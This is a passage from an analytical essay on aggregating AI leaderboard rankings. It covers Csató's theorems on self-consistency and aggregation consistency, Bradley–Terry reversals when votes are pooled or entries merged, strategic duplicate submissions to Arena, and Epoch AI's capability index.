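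In the same HELM data, mean win rate is often unstable without such structure. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. At least one pair among the original 15 changed order in 44 of the 57 subjects. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so one reversal is a small change, but reversals can occur near the top of the ranking. In High School World History, adding a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

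All the language models tested date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer models may trade accuracy against speed differently. An operator would have to repeat the check on current data, and again whenever a model is added to the list.

Checking that the rankings are single-peaked within each category does not rule out a cycle either. Suppose one coding benchmark ranks three models A, B, C, and two writing benchmarks rank them B, C, A and C, A, B. The rankings are single-peaked within each category, but across all three benchmarks A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three.

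## Why pooled pairwise votes cannot satisfy both demands

Averaging a complete score table meets both demands. For pairwise votes, Csató proved that no method can be both self-consistent and aggregation consistent.

### The proof with four models

Take four models with one vote for each pair listed here:

| Pair | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | tie | no vote |
| B and C | tie | C wins |
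| C and D | tie | no vote |
| D and A | tie | tie |
| A and C | no vote | C wins |
| B and D | no vote | tie |

Suppose that a method is self-consistent, so better results or stronger opponents earn a higher rank.

In the writing category, A and C both tied with B and D. Since they have the same results against the same opponents, they must share a rank. B and D must also share a rank, because both tied with A and C. If B and D ranked above A and C, then A would have tied with two stronger models and B with two weaker ones, so A would have to rank above B, which is a contradiction. Ranking A and C above B and D leads to the same problem, so all four models must share a rank in writing.

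In coding, A and B both lost to C and tied with D, so they rank equally. C beat A and B, while D only tied with them, so C ranks above D.

If the method is also aggregation consistent, A and B tie in the overall ranking because they tie in both categories, and C ranks above D because C leads in coding and the two tie in writing.

In the pooled votes, A and B have identical coding records. In writing, A ties with B and D, while B ties with A and C. A's tie with B and B's tie with A are against equally strong opponents, since A and B tie overall. That leaves A's tie with D and B's tie with C, and C is stronger than D. So B has the same results as A against opponents that are at least as strong, one of them strictly stronger. Self-consistency therefore requires B to rank above A, but aggregation consistency requires a tie, so no method can satisfy both.

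Order preservation applies only when the numbers of votes are in the same proportions in both categories. This example meets that condition because every model has two votes in writing and two in coding, so it also proves that no self-consistent method satisfies order preservation. The conflict is therefore not a case of Simpson's paradox.

The proof also holds for any method of computing the overall ranking, because it uses only the category rankings, the requirement that the overall ranking agree with them, and self-consistency on the pooled votes. For example, averaging self-consistent category ratings would tie A and B overall, which preserves aggregation consistency but violates self-consistency on the pooled votes.

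### Why three models are too few

With three models, the row sum satisfies both demands. It is aggregation consistent for any number of models. It violates self-consistency only because it ignores the strength of opponents when two models have the same results, and this violation can't occur with three models.

Suppose there are only three models, A, B and C, and self-consistency applies to A and B, so they have the same number of votes. Apart from the votes between them, A and B each have the same number of votes against C. If they also have the same results, their row sums are equal, so they are equally strong opponents for each other. Neither can then have the stronger list of opponents. A fourth model, D, removes this restriction because B can have votes against C where A has votes against D.

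This doesn't make every method safe with three models. The Simpson example had only A, B and one shared opponent, and the Bradley–Terry fit still reversed A and B. But there the two models had very different numbers of votes in each category. If *d* is a model's number of votes, the number between A and B in a three-model contest is

$$m_{AB} = \frac{d_A + d_B - d_C}{2}$$

and similarly for the other pairs. If all three models have equally many votes, every pair has therefore met equally often, and the data are complete. Least squares and Bradley–Terry then give the same order as the row sum, so they satisfy both demands. An example in which every model has the same number of votes needs at least four models.

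### A leaderboard with leads instead of ties

Csató's proof turns on exact ties, which hardly ever occur on a leaderboard. But we can adjust the votes slightly so that A leads B in both categories and still falls behind overall. Give each listed pair 100 votes, with the first model's wins first:

| Pair | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 52–48 | no votes |
| B and C | 50–50 | 10–90 |
| C and D | 50–50 | no votes |
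| D and A | 50–50 | 48–52 |
| A and C | no votes | 10–90 |
| B and D | no votes | 50–50 |

These are the Bradley–Terry ratings in Elo points, with the average of the four models set to zero:

| Model | Writing | Coding | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −89 | −55 |
| B | −5 | −99 | −40 |
| C | −2 | +288 | +110 |
| D | +2 | −101 | −15 |

A leads B by about 10 points in each category but trails by about 15 on the pooled votes, even though every model has 200 votes in writing and 200 in coding. The reversal between A and D is larger. A leads D by 3 points in writing and 12 in coding, and won 102 of the 200 votes between them, but trails by about 40 points on the pooled votes.

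The category ratings are easy to check by hand because the pairs in each category form a ring. The fit has to match every model's total number of wins, so it can only shift the win rates around the ring by an equal amount. In writing, the observed rates from A to B to C to D and back to A are 52%, 50%, 50% and 50%. No set of ratings can produce all four, since the rating differences around a ring must sum to zero. Lowering each rate by half a percentage point fixes this and gives A a 51.5% chance against B, a lead of 10.4 rating points. In coding, the ring runs from C to A to D to B, and the shift is about a quarter of a percentage point. This puts A 12.1 rating points above D and B 1.8 above D, so A leads B by 10.2.

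With so few votes, the gaps between A and B could easily be due to chance, since their standard errors range from 23 to 42 points. With 10,000 votes per pair in the same proportions, the ratings would be the same and all three gaps would be more than twice their standard errors. If A gets one extra vote, the vote counts are no longer equal and self-consistency no longer constrains the order of A and B, but the ratings barely change and the reversal remains.

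Arena's equal weighting of pairs would make the problem worse by widening B's lead to about 28 points. It halves the weight of each pooled vote between A and D or between B and C, because those two pairs met in both categories. The pooled data are then effectively complete, so the order follows each model's average win rate over its three opponents, which is 37.7% for A and 42.7% for B. Complete pooled data don't guarantee agreement if the data within each category have gaps.

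### Where B's lead comes from

A narrowly beat B in writing. In coding, both did equally badly against C, and A did slightly better against D. B's only advantage is that it split its writing votes with C, while A split its with D.

This is worth almost nothing in the writing category, because C and D are about equally strong there. But the pooled fit puts C 125 points above D. That lead comes from coding, and the fit applies it to the writing votes as well.

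The fit gives B a 30% chance of beating C in either category. B's 50 writing wins against C are 20 more than expected and its 10 coding wins are 20 fewer, so the two differences almost cancel. A won 18 fewer coding votes against C than expected, and it has no writing votes against C to offset them. Because each model's total expected wins must equal its actual wins, A's rating falls until its wins against B and D together exceed expectations by 18.

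Least squares shows the same effect in a single equation. Subtract B's equation from A's, and divide by 100, the number of votes for each listed pair:

$$5(q_A - q_B) + (q_C - q_D) = 0.12$$

The 0.12 comes from A's better results, since its row sum is −72 and B's is −84. The term $q_C - q_D$ appears because B was compared with C in 100 more votes than A was, and A was compared with D in 100 more votes than B was. B leads overall whenever C's lead over D is greater than 0.12. Here that lead is 0.337, so A trails B by 0.043 overall, even though A leads by 0.03 in writing and 0.02 in coding.

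### Independence of irrelevant matches

In that equation, the order of A and B depends on the gap between C and D, and votes between C and D affect that gap. Some people would object to this on principle. Independence of irrelevant matches requires that the order of A and B not depend on comparisons that involve neither. If two sets of votes differ only in the votes between C and D, the method must order A and B the same way in both. By applying this repeatedly, we can change every vote that doesn't involve A or B without affecting their order. With fewer than four models, every comparison involves A or B, so the condition rules nothing out.

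This condition is weaker in one respect than independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in Arrow's theorem. When we compare A with B, it allows A's results against C to count and excludes only C's results against other models.

The row sum satisfies it, since a vote between C and D changes neither A's total nor B's. But Csató proved that no self-consistent method does. The proof needs only the writing votes from the four-model example, changed so that D beats C while A and B, B and C, and D and A still tie.

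- A and C both met B and D. Both tied with B, but A tied with D while C lost. So A ranks above C.
- D and B both met A and C. Both tied with A, but D beat C while B tied. So D ranks above B.
- Suppose B ranks at least as high as A. Then D ranks above C as well. A's ties are with B and D, and B's are with A and C. B is at least as strong as A, and D is stronger than C, so A must rank above B. This contradicts the assumption.

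A therefore ranks above B. If C beats D instead, swapping A with B and C with D gives the previous case, so B ranks above A. One vote between C and D has reversed the order of A and B. Each model appears in only two votes, and no pair has more than one.

Csató shows that this independence follows from aggregation consistency together with the two mild conditions from Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem: neutrality (names don't matter) and symmetry (all models tie if wins and losses balance for every pair). Leaderboard operators therefore can't drop independence and keep aggregation consistency unless they also give up one of these more basic conditions.

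We first show that reversing every result reverses the order of A and B. Suppose A ranks above B on a set of votes and still ranks at least as high as B after we reverse them all. If we pool the two sets, aggregation consistency puts A ahead. But each win in the pool has a matching loss, so symmetry requires a tie. This is a contradiction, so B must rank above A on the reversed votes.

Now suppose two sets of votes, *T* and *T′*, differ only in the votes between C and D, but A ranks at least as high as B on *T* and below B on *T′*.

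1. Reverse the results in *T* and add them to *T′*. B is at least level with A on the reversed votes and ahead on *T′*, so B is ahead on the sum. Wins and losses now balance for every pair except possibly C and D.
2. Make a copy of this sum, reverse its results, and swap the names of A and B. The reversal puts A ahead, and the swap puts B ahead again. Any imbalance between C and D is now the opposite of what it was.
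3. Add the original sum and the changed copy. Aggregation consistency puts B ahead. But wins and losses balance for every pair, so symmetry requires a tie.

The contradiction proves that changing the votes between C and D can't change the order of A and B. All three conditions are necessary. For example, a method could score each model by the row sum of the model before it in an alphabetical list. This method would be consistent and symmetric but not neutral, and votes between C and D could change the order of A and B.

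Any neutral and symmetric method that adjusts for opponents' other results must therefore fail aggregation consistency on some data. This fits Csató's earlier finding that only one of six methods, the row sum, was aggregation consistent. The other five were least squares, a compromise between least squares and the row sum, and three versions of "fair bets", which gives more weight to wins over stronger opponents.

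The two results together also prove that aggregation consistency and self-consistency conflict, but only for neutral and symmetric methods. The four-model proof needs neither condition, so it also covers self-consistent methods that violate both. For example, suppose A and B tie with each other, C and D tie with each other, and there are no other votes. A self-consistent method may rank A and B above C and D, because under that ranking A and B each tied with a stronger model than C and D did.

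### Ranking the nodes of a graph

Independence of irrelevant matches prohibits any influence from votes between other models. Relaxing it to let those votes matter only through the opponents' ranks may not avoid the conflict. In *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) had already proved that a condition of this kind fails for a related problem, in which the nodes of a network vote for one another, as web pages do by linking to other pages.

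When nodes vote for one another, the counterpart of self-consistency is strong transitivity. If each of node *y*'s voters can be matched with a different voter for node *x* that ranks at least as high, then *x* must rank at least as high as *y*. Node *x* must rank strictly higher if it has voters left over or if any of its matched voters ranks strictly higher than the voter it is matched with. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, violates strong transitivity because it divides each page's influence among all the pages it links to. It satisfies weak transitivity, which matches only voters that cast the same number of votes.

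The other condition, ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the order of two nodes depend only on how their voters rank relative to one another, not on who the voters are or how large the gaps between them are. If one higher-ranked voter outweighs two lower-ranked ones in one part of the network, the same must hold everywhere.

No method that works for every network satisfies both weak transitivity and this form of independence. The proof uses two networks. In both, two equally ranked nodes (the twins) each receive votes from *b* and *c*, and *b* receives one vote from each twin. The other votes put *c* last among these four nodes in one network and first in the other.

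When *c* is last, *b* must rank above the twins. Otherwise the twins' voters would be weaker than *b*'s, and transitivity would put *b* above the twins. When *c* is first, *b* must rank below the twins, because otherwise the twins' voters would be stronger than *b*'s. In both networks, each twin has one vote from a node above it and one from a node below it, while *b* has two votes from nodes ranked between those two. Independence therefore requires *b* and the twins to be in the same order in both networks, which contradicts the opposite orders required by transitivity.

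As in Csató's theorem, three nodes are too few for a conflict. Strong transitivity conflicts with independence when there are at least four nodes, and weak transitivity when there are at least five. The conflict also remains when every node casts exactly one vote, or when the nodes form two groups, such as buyers and sellers, that vote only for each other.

Altman and Tennenholtz conclude that a transitive ranking needs either numerical calculations or rules that apply to the whole network. Bradley–Terry is a numerical calculation, so whether one win over a strong model outweighs two over weak ones depends on how far apart the models are in strength. Counting votes satisfies independence but not transitivity, much as the row sum satisfies independence of irrelevant matches but not self-consistency. Altman and Tennenholtz prove that vote counting is the only method that satisfies their independence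 condition, ignores the voters' names, and breaks a tie in favour of a node that gains a vote.

### Does each model have a single strength?

Csató would keep self-consistency and give up both independence of irrelevant matches and aggregation consistency. This is persuasive within one category, because if A and B have the same record in writing but B's opponents were better at writing, B has done better.

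Across categories, self-consistency also relies on the assumption from the K and L example that each model has one strength, whatever the request is about. This is natural in one of Csató's examples, which adds up players' results from the two halves of a season, because the players play the same game throughout. But a model's strength at coding may differ from its strength at writing. In the leaderboard example, B gets credit for splitting its writing votes with a model rated +110, though the writing votes alone put that model at −2.

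Some evidence suggests that real models differ in this way. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied eight of Arena's categories from March 2024 to September 2026. At each date they took every developer's highest-rated model and removed the effects of the model's overall strength and each category's average level from its category ratings. If models differed only in overall strength, only noise would remain. But for 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the remainder had the same sign in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models always did better in creative writing than their overall strength implied, and Anthropic's always did worse in English.

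If the signs were random and independent from quarter to quarter, we would expect fewer than one such combination in this period. But the same model can remain a developer's best for several quarters, so the signs are not independent and 29 overstates the evidence. Most other combinations fluctuated around zero. Raman and colleagues also found that these differences grew at first and have since shrunk. A single strength therefore describes these models only approximately, though the approximation may have improved.

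A defender of self-consistency can reply that any single overall rating depends on the same assumption. An operator who ranks C first overall is telling readers that C is the strongest model, so it would be odd to treat C as an ordinary opponent when rating B. If strength in coding can't be compared with strength in writing, the operator shouldn't publish an overall ranking.

This is a good defence of self-consistency for a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, which assumes that each model has the same strength in every vote. It is less convincing for overall ratings in general. We can average a student's grades without assuming that the student is equally good at French and physics. Similarly, an average of C's coding and writing ratings summarizes two strengths without using C's coding results to judge B's writing.

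The votes can help show which view is right. If each model had one strength, the coding, writing and pooled fits would all estimate the same strengths. With enough votes, and a chain of comparisons linking all the models in each category, the three fits would converge, and any clear lead in both categories would also appear in the pooled ranking. A reversal that persists with plenty of votes is therefore evidence against the single-strength assumption used to justify pooling.

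The leaderboard example fails this test even with 100 votes per pair. The pooled fit predicts that B will win 30 of its 100 writing votes against C, with a standard error of about 4.6. B actually won 50, more than four standard errors above the prediction. The data that put B ahead of A also show that C's overall rating poorly predicts its strength in writing.

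## What happens when several models are merged into one entry

Under any self-consistent method, votes between C and D can decide the order of A and B. If a leaderboard lists C and D as a single entry, those votes no longer count, because an entry can't be compared with itself. The order of A and B may then change even though nobody has voted differently.

### Csató's theorem on merging journals

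Csató proved this for academic journals. The data are a citation matrix, in which $c_{ij}$ is the number of citations that journal *i* has received from journal *j*. For a leaderboard, $c_{ij}$ would be the number of votes that model *i* won against model *j*. Merging *i* and *j* into an entry *M* gives, for every other journal *k*,

$$c_{kM} = c_{ki} + c_{kj}, \qquad c_{Mk} = c_{ik} + c_{jk}$$

Merging drops the citations between *i* and *j* and leaves all other entries the same. Csató gives the example of a reader who merges the other disciplines into one block because they only want to rank economics journals.

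The row sum is invariant to merging, meaning that the order of the other entries never changes, because merging C and D changes neither A's wins and losses nor B's. The win rate is invariant for the same reason. But no self-consistent method is, and four models with one vote per listed pair are enough to prove it:

| Pair | Before merging | After merging C and D |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | tie | tie |
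| A and C | tie | tie with the merged entry |
| B and D | tie | tie with the merged entry |
| C and D | C wins | dropped |

The first column is the example that ruled out independence of irrelevant matches, with C and D renamed, so a self-consistent method must rank A above B.

After the merger, each of the three entries has tied with the other two. If A ranked above B, B would have the same results as A but against stronger opponents, so B would have to rank above A. The same argument rules out B ranking above A, so the two must rank equally, and A loses its lead.

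### A gap in the proof, and a way to close it

In Csató's manuscript of September 2019, the axiom preserves only "at least as high". If A ranks at least as high as B before the merger, it must do so afterwards. This allows a lead to become a tie, which is all that happens in the example. The last step of the proof nevertheless assumes that A's strict lead survives. It therefore needs a stronger axiom, in which *T* is the original table, *T′* is the merged one and *k* and *l* are any two models outside the merger:

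$$f_k(T) \ge f_l(T) \iff f_k(T') \ge f_l(T')$$

This version preserves both leads and ties, and it is what "the order stays the same" ordinarily means.

The theorem is also true with the weaker axiom, but the proof needs a fifth model. Suppose that A ties with B and with C, B ties with D, and E beats C and D.

- Merge E with C. The new entry ties with A and beats D, which is the four-model example again, so A must rank above B.
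- Merge E with D instead. Now the new entry ties with B and beats C, so B must rank above A.

If B had ranked at least as high as A in the original data, the weaker axiom would have kept B at least as high after the first merger. So A must have ranked above B. By the same reasoning, the second merger implies that B ranked above A, a contradiction. Each of the five models has two votes and no pair has more than one, so Csató's remark that tidy data are unlikely to help still applies.

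### C and C-mini

On a leaderboard, merging can turn a clear lead into a clear deficit. Suppose that one company has entered a large model, C, and a small one, C-mini, and that these are all the votes:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A and B | 45–55 |
| A and C | 50–50 |
| B and C-mini | 50–50 |
| C and C-mini | 90–10 |

The Bradley–Terry ratings, in Elo points with an average of zero, are:

| Model | C and C-mini separate | C and C-mini merged |
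|---|---|---|
| A | +24.6 | −11.6 |
| B | −24.6 | +11.6 |
| C | +109.8 | 0 (merged entry) |
| C-mini | −109.8 | |

A leads B by about 49 points when the entries are separate and trails by about 23 when they are merged. When the entries are separate, the 90–10 result between C and C-mini shows that A drew with the stronger model and B with the weaker one. Merging removes that result, so A and B appear to have drawn with the same opponent. The only remaining difference between them is their direct contest, which B won.

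With 100 votes per pair, the standard errors of the two gaps are about 31 and 28 points, so the reversal could be noise. With 1,000 votes per pair in the same proportions, both gaps would be more than twice their standard errors.

A single strength per model fits these votes rather badly, since the separate fit gives A a 57% chance against B and A won only 45% of their votes. But the reversal can also happen when the fit is good. If the votes are instead 55–45 for A against B, 40–60 for A against C, 60–40 for B against C-mini and 73–27 for C against C-mini, Bradley–Terry fits almost perfectly and puts A about 35 points ahead of B. After the merger, A has 95 wins in 200 votes and B has 105, so A again trails by 23 points, even though it beat B directly.

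This is worse than a reversal between categories, which goes away with enough votes if each model has a single level of strength. Here each model does, but the merged entry doesn't, because it performs like C against A and like C-mini against B. In this example the separate ranking is better, because the merged one loses the information about which of the two models each opponent faced.

Under least squares and Bradley–Terry, merging two models can change the order of two others only if matchmaking is uneven. Suppose A has met C, C-mini and every other model as many times as B has. Both methods then rank whichever of A and B has more wins first. Merging C and C-mini doesn't change how many wins A and B have, and they still have equal numbers of votes against each opponent, so their order stays the same. With complete votes, this holds for every pair of models outside the merger.

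### When leaderboards face this choice

A leaderboard can merge two versions of a model without anyone deciding to, if a company replaces the model behind an unchanged name and new votes are added to the same entry. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, treats each score as belonging to one version of a model in one setup. It recommends dating every run and testing again when a provider changes the model it serves. A leaderboard based on votes could do the equivalent by starting a new entry for each dated version, or snapshot.

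Many models can answer either immediately or after intermediate reasoning, and the two modes can behave differently. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared how conventional the one-word answers of 105 models were. Among 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers as normally served than with reasoning off. If the two modes also win votes at different rates, and different opponents have met them in different proportions, merging them could cause the same trouble as merging C and C-mini.

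Keeping every variant separate has drawbacks too, because each entry gets fewer votes, which makes its rating noisier, and readers face a longer list. If two snapshots are practically identical, merging them loses little and makes the estimate more precise. Otherwise, an operator who only wants a shorter list can fit the ratings with all the entries separate and then hide some of the rows. This can't change the order of the remaining rows, because the ratings aren't refitted. If the operator hides C-mini, for example, the visible row must be labelled as the rating of C alone.

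### Merging, splitting and duplicating

Invariance to merging is easy to confuse with independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in Arrow's theorem. Csató points out that Arrow's condition keeps the list of alternatives fixed and lets preferences about alternatives other than A and B change, whereas a merger changes the list but keeps all the results between A and B. A fixed-weight mean of benchmark scores fails Arrow's condition but is unaffected by merging other models.

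Majority comparison passes both tests because, as Gordienko and colleagues note, adding or removing other models does not affect it. Mean win rate can change when other models join or leave the list.

Invariance to splitting is a narrower requirement than invariance to merging. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij proposed it for journals in 2004. As Serrano (2004) describes it in *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence*, if a journal is divided into two halves with identical citations, each half gets half the original value, and the other journals' values don't change. It is one of five axioms that together single out what Palacios-Huerta and Volij call the invariant method, which gives more weight to citations from influential journals. Splitting invariance doesn't apply to C and C-mini, because their records are very different.

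Bradley–Terry satisfies the corresponding condition for votes. If C's votes are divided between two entries with the same win rates against every opponent, the fitting equations still hold when both entries have C's old strength. Bradley–Terry therefore handles an even split of one model correctly, although it fails badly when unlike models are merged.

A duplicate is different again, because it brings additional votes. Suppose that every pair of models has met 100 times, and that A and B have these numbers of wins:

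| | Against each other | Against C | Against a copy of C | Against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 60 | 35 | 205 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

Since the votes are complete, Bradley–Terry ranks A and B by their total wins. B leads 150 to 145 without the copy of C, but A leads with it, because A's best result, which is against C, now counts twice. If C's original 100 votes against each opponent had been split equally between C and the copy, B would have stayed ahead.

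Arena's equal weighting of pairs removes this safeguard, because it counts two half-sized entries as much as two full ones. Splitting C evenly would put A ahead of B, and merging the halves would reverse that. This matters when a site lists one model separately for each company that hosts it, as Arena did with Seedream 4.

### How duplicates help their makers

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that duplicates can also help the company that submits them, even if Bradley–Terry describes voters perfectly. Each copy gets its own random sample of votes, so a company with two copies can take the luckier result. Adding a copy also changes the competition, which may help or hurt the company, but with enough models and votes this effect is too small to cancel the gain. The proof assumes that the copied model could realistically come first, but isn't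 certain to, on some leaderboard the company cares about.

To see how large the gain could be, the researchers simulated new votes, using Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. A single copy raised some models by about eight places on average on the coding, expert and multi-turn boards, where each pair had fewer than 30 votes. Gains were much smaller on the main text board, which had more votes per pair, and nearly vanished for the very best and worst models. The models that gained the most had many close rivals, so a few lucky rating points could move them up several places.

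In 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena's live site twice, and one copy ranked several places above the other. Arena replied that scores such as 1,069 and 1,054 had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is a fair defence of the scores, but a company that enters a model twice exploits this noise, and Arena's stated policy lets providers submit as many variants as they like, as long as the site has capacity.

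### Ratings built to ignore duplicates

As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each company ranks its own models. The site fits Bradley–Terry as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its maker ranked above it. If a company enters two copies, the second can't finish above the first, and the company has to choose which one is first before seeing the votes. With this rule, copies gained almost nothing on average in the simulations, though a few models still rose by up to about two places.

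The method depends on what companies know and are willing to report. If they rank their own models correctly, the largest error in the scores never increases. In the simulations, the method's ranking also stayed more accurate than Arena's until the companies' rankings became very noisy. But a company might rank a weaker open model first to keep an unlucky result for its closed model from lowering the open model's score. Applying the caps separately on each leaderboard removes that incentive, but two models can then appear in different orders on different boards. And if companies may add entries over time, a company could keep submitting copies of a model, ranking each new copy first, until one got a lucky score.

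Another drawback is that the method isn't monotone, so a model can lose a place by doing better. Suppose a company places its model X above Y, and the fitted scores are 1,500 for X and 1,505 for Y. The method caps Y's published score at 1,500. If Y now wins a vote it had lost to X, X's fitted score might drop to 1,499 and Y's rise to 1,506. Y's published score then falls to 1,499, which may put it below a third model.

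Other researchers have built duplicate invariance into the rating itself. Under the strict definition in *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a copy must get the same rating as the original, and no other rating may change. The method treats evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player's reward is its own model's score on that task minus the other model's score. The task player's reward is the size of that difference, so it prefers tasks that separate the models.

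A model's rating is the average amount a player would gain or lose by always switching to that model when the players' choices are in equilibrium. No switch is profitable in equilibrium, so ratings are never above zero. To get a unique answer, the algorithm minimizes the largest gain, fixes the ratings that reach that minimum, and repeats for the rest. Adding a copy of a model only repeats an existing condition and creates more ways to divide the same probability. This leaves the possible gains unchanged, so the ratings stay the same.

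On LiveBench data from August 2024, with 18 tasks, this method put GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a four-way tie for first. Marris and colleagues see this as sensible because each model was better than the others at something, but it won't satisfy a reader who wants one winner. The method guarantees that a model at least as good as another on every task ranks at least as high, but it doesn't guarantee that a lead on one task breaks a tie, which aggregation consistency would require. It also needs every model's result on every task. The test used LiveBench because Arena has votes on only two models for most requests.

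Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) worried more about duplicate requests in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In their simulations, developers who repeatedly maximized Elo ratings came to specialize in whichever skill the requests over-represented. Under their game-based alternative, ratings don't change when models or requests are duplicated, but games of this kind can have many equilibria, so the ratings depend on a rule for choosing one. The usual rule spreads probability as evenly as possible over the options, which would give an option more weight each time somebody copied it, so they had to design a measure of evenness that accounts for copies. They also needed a verdict for every pair of models on every request, and used a Gemini model as the judge, which they warn may favour Gemini models.

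Some methods leave even more of the ranking undecided. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) assigns each model a probability of being chosen instead of a rank. Adding copies or strictly worse variants of a model doesn't distort the outcome for the original models, but the method doesn't rank models with zero probability against each other. Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that accepts majority results starting with the most decisive and skips any that would create a cycle, gives a full order, and copies don't change its winner. This guarantee assumes that every voter ranks all the models. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested several methods while data were still coming in, and ranking errors generally rose when eight near-copies were added to the original eight competitors.

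### Ranking companies by their models

A ranking of companies needs a rule for combining each company's models into one position. Bouyssou and Marchant (2010), in *Consistent bibliometric rankings of authors and of journals*, studied a similar problem. Suppose two authors have written the same number of papers, each working alone and publishing in a journal that publishes nobody else. The authors should then rank in the same order as their journals. This can fail under common measures, such as the h-index for authors (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) and average citations per paper for journals. If one author has two papers with two citations each, and the other has two papers with one and four citations, the first has the higher h-index, 2 against 1, but the second author's journal has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.

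They proved that this condition, together with nine others, leaves only one pair of rankings, which ranks journals by average citations per paper and authors by total citations. Each author gets either all of a paper's citations or a share of them, depending on how one of the nine conditions treats co-authors. The result depends heavily on these nine conditions, and some are debatable, such as the rule that a citation counts the same whoever makes it.

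For AI, the corresponding minimum requirement is that two companies with one model each should rank in the same order as their models. Bouyssou and Marchant also suggest a stronger condition for groups. For companies with the same number of models, it means that company X should rank at least as high as company Y if each of X's models can be paired with a different one of Y's models that ranks no higher.

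Merging each company's votes can violate this. Suppose all the models have met the same outside opponent:

| Company | Large model | Small model | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 of 100 (70%) | 405 of 900 (45%) | 475 of 1,000 (47.5%) |
| Y | 612 of 900 (68%) | 43 of 100 (43%) | 655 of 1,000 (65.5%) |

X has a better large model and a better small model than Y, but ranks far below it because most of X's votes are for its small model. This is Simpson's paradox with models in place of categories.

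Ranking companies by the average rating of their models, or by their best model, satisfies the condition for groups. Averaging lowers a company's score when it releases a cheap small model alongside its flagship. Ranking by the best model avoids this and probably comes closest to what people mean by the leading AI company, but it is also the rule under which a company benefits from extra copies of its models.

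More elaborate rules can conflict with the ranking of the models themselves. *Ordinally Consistent Tournament Solutions* (Sprumont, 2016) considers contests in which every pair has a winner. It requires that each competitor be ranked by the strength of the set it has beaten, and that the order of the sets depend only on the order of the competitors. Ranking each set by its strongest member meets both requirements, but it ties all competitors whenever a chain of wins leads from each one to every other.

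Adding up points for places doesn't work. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Sprumont shows that the order would have to be A, B, D, C, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A then gets 3 + 1 = 4 points for beating B and C, and D also gets 4 for beating A. So A and D should tie, but the order puts A first and D third. Comparing the strongest members first, then the second strongest, and so on, fails in this example too.

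## Missing scores and fitted capability indexes

Benchmark scores can cause conflicts when models take different tests, just as votes do when models meet different opponents. A weighted mean is both monotone and consistent on a complete table, but large tables are seldom complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table's 6,802 cells.

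### Why a plain mean fails

Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page that compares this model with three others, lists scores for two models that have no listed test in common. A Google DeepMind model released in November 2025 averages 86% on three tests, which cover competition mathematics, science questions and software repairs. An OpenAI model released in October 2025 averages 41% on chess puzzles and two other mathematics tests.

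A plain mean would put Google's model 44 points ahead of OpenAI's, mostly because Google's model was scored on easier tests. Claude Opus 4.5, which was scored on all six tests, averaged 83% on the three used for Google's model and 18% on the three used for OpenAI's. On Epoch AI's index, which also uses scores that the page doesn't list, Google's and OpenAI's models are almost level, at 153 and 151.

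### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the expected score rises with ability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent and a slope added.

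Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. If Claude Opus 4.5 does well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is probably harder, and the index allows for that difficulty when rating a model tested only on the second.

The 2025 version fitted the values by least squares. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability, and Epoch AI publishes the mean with a 90% interval. The interval for OpenAI's o3 is 145.3 to 148.5, so a two-point gap like the one above may not reflect a real difference in ability.

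Both versions leave missing scores out of the fit. This can bias the results when the reason a score is missing is related to how well the model would have done, which is often the case because developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad scores alike.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero. Where it knows some questions are faulty, it also rescales the highest achievable score to one. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers. If a model has several settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark. A model needs at least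 four scores between 10% and 90% to be listed, because scores near the ends of the range are weak evidence of ability.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

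### The conflict returns

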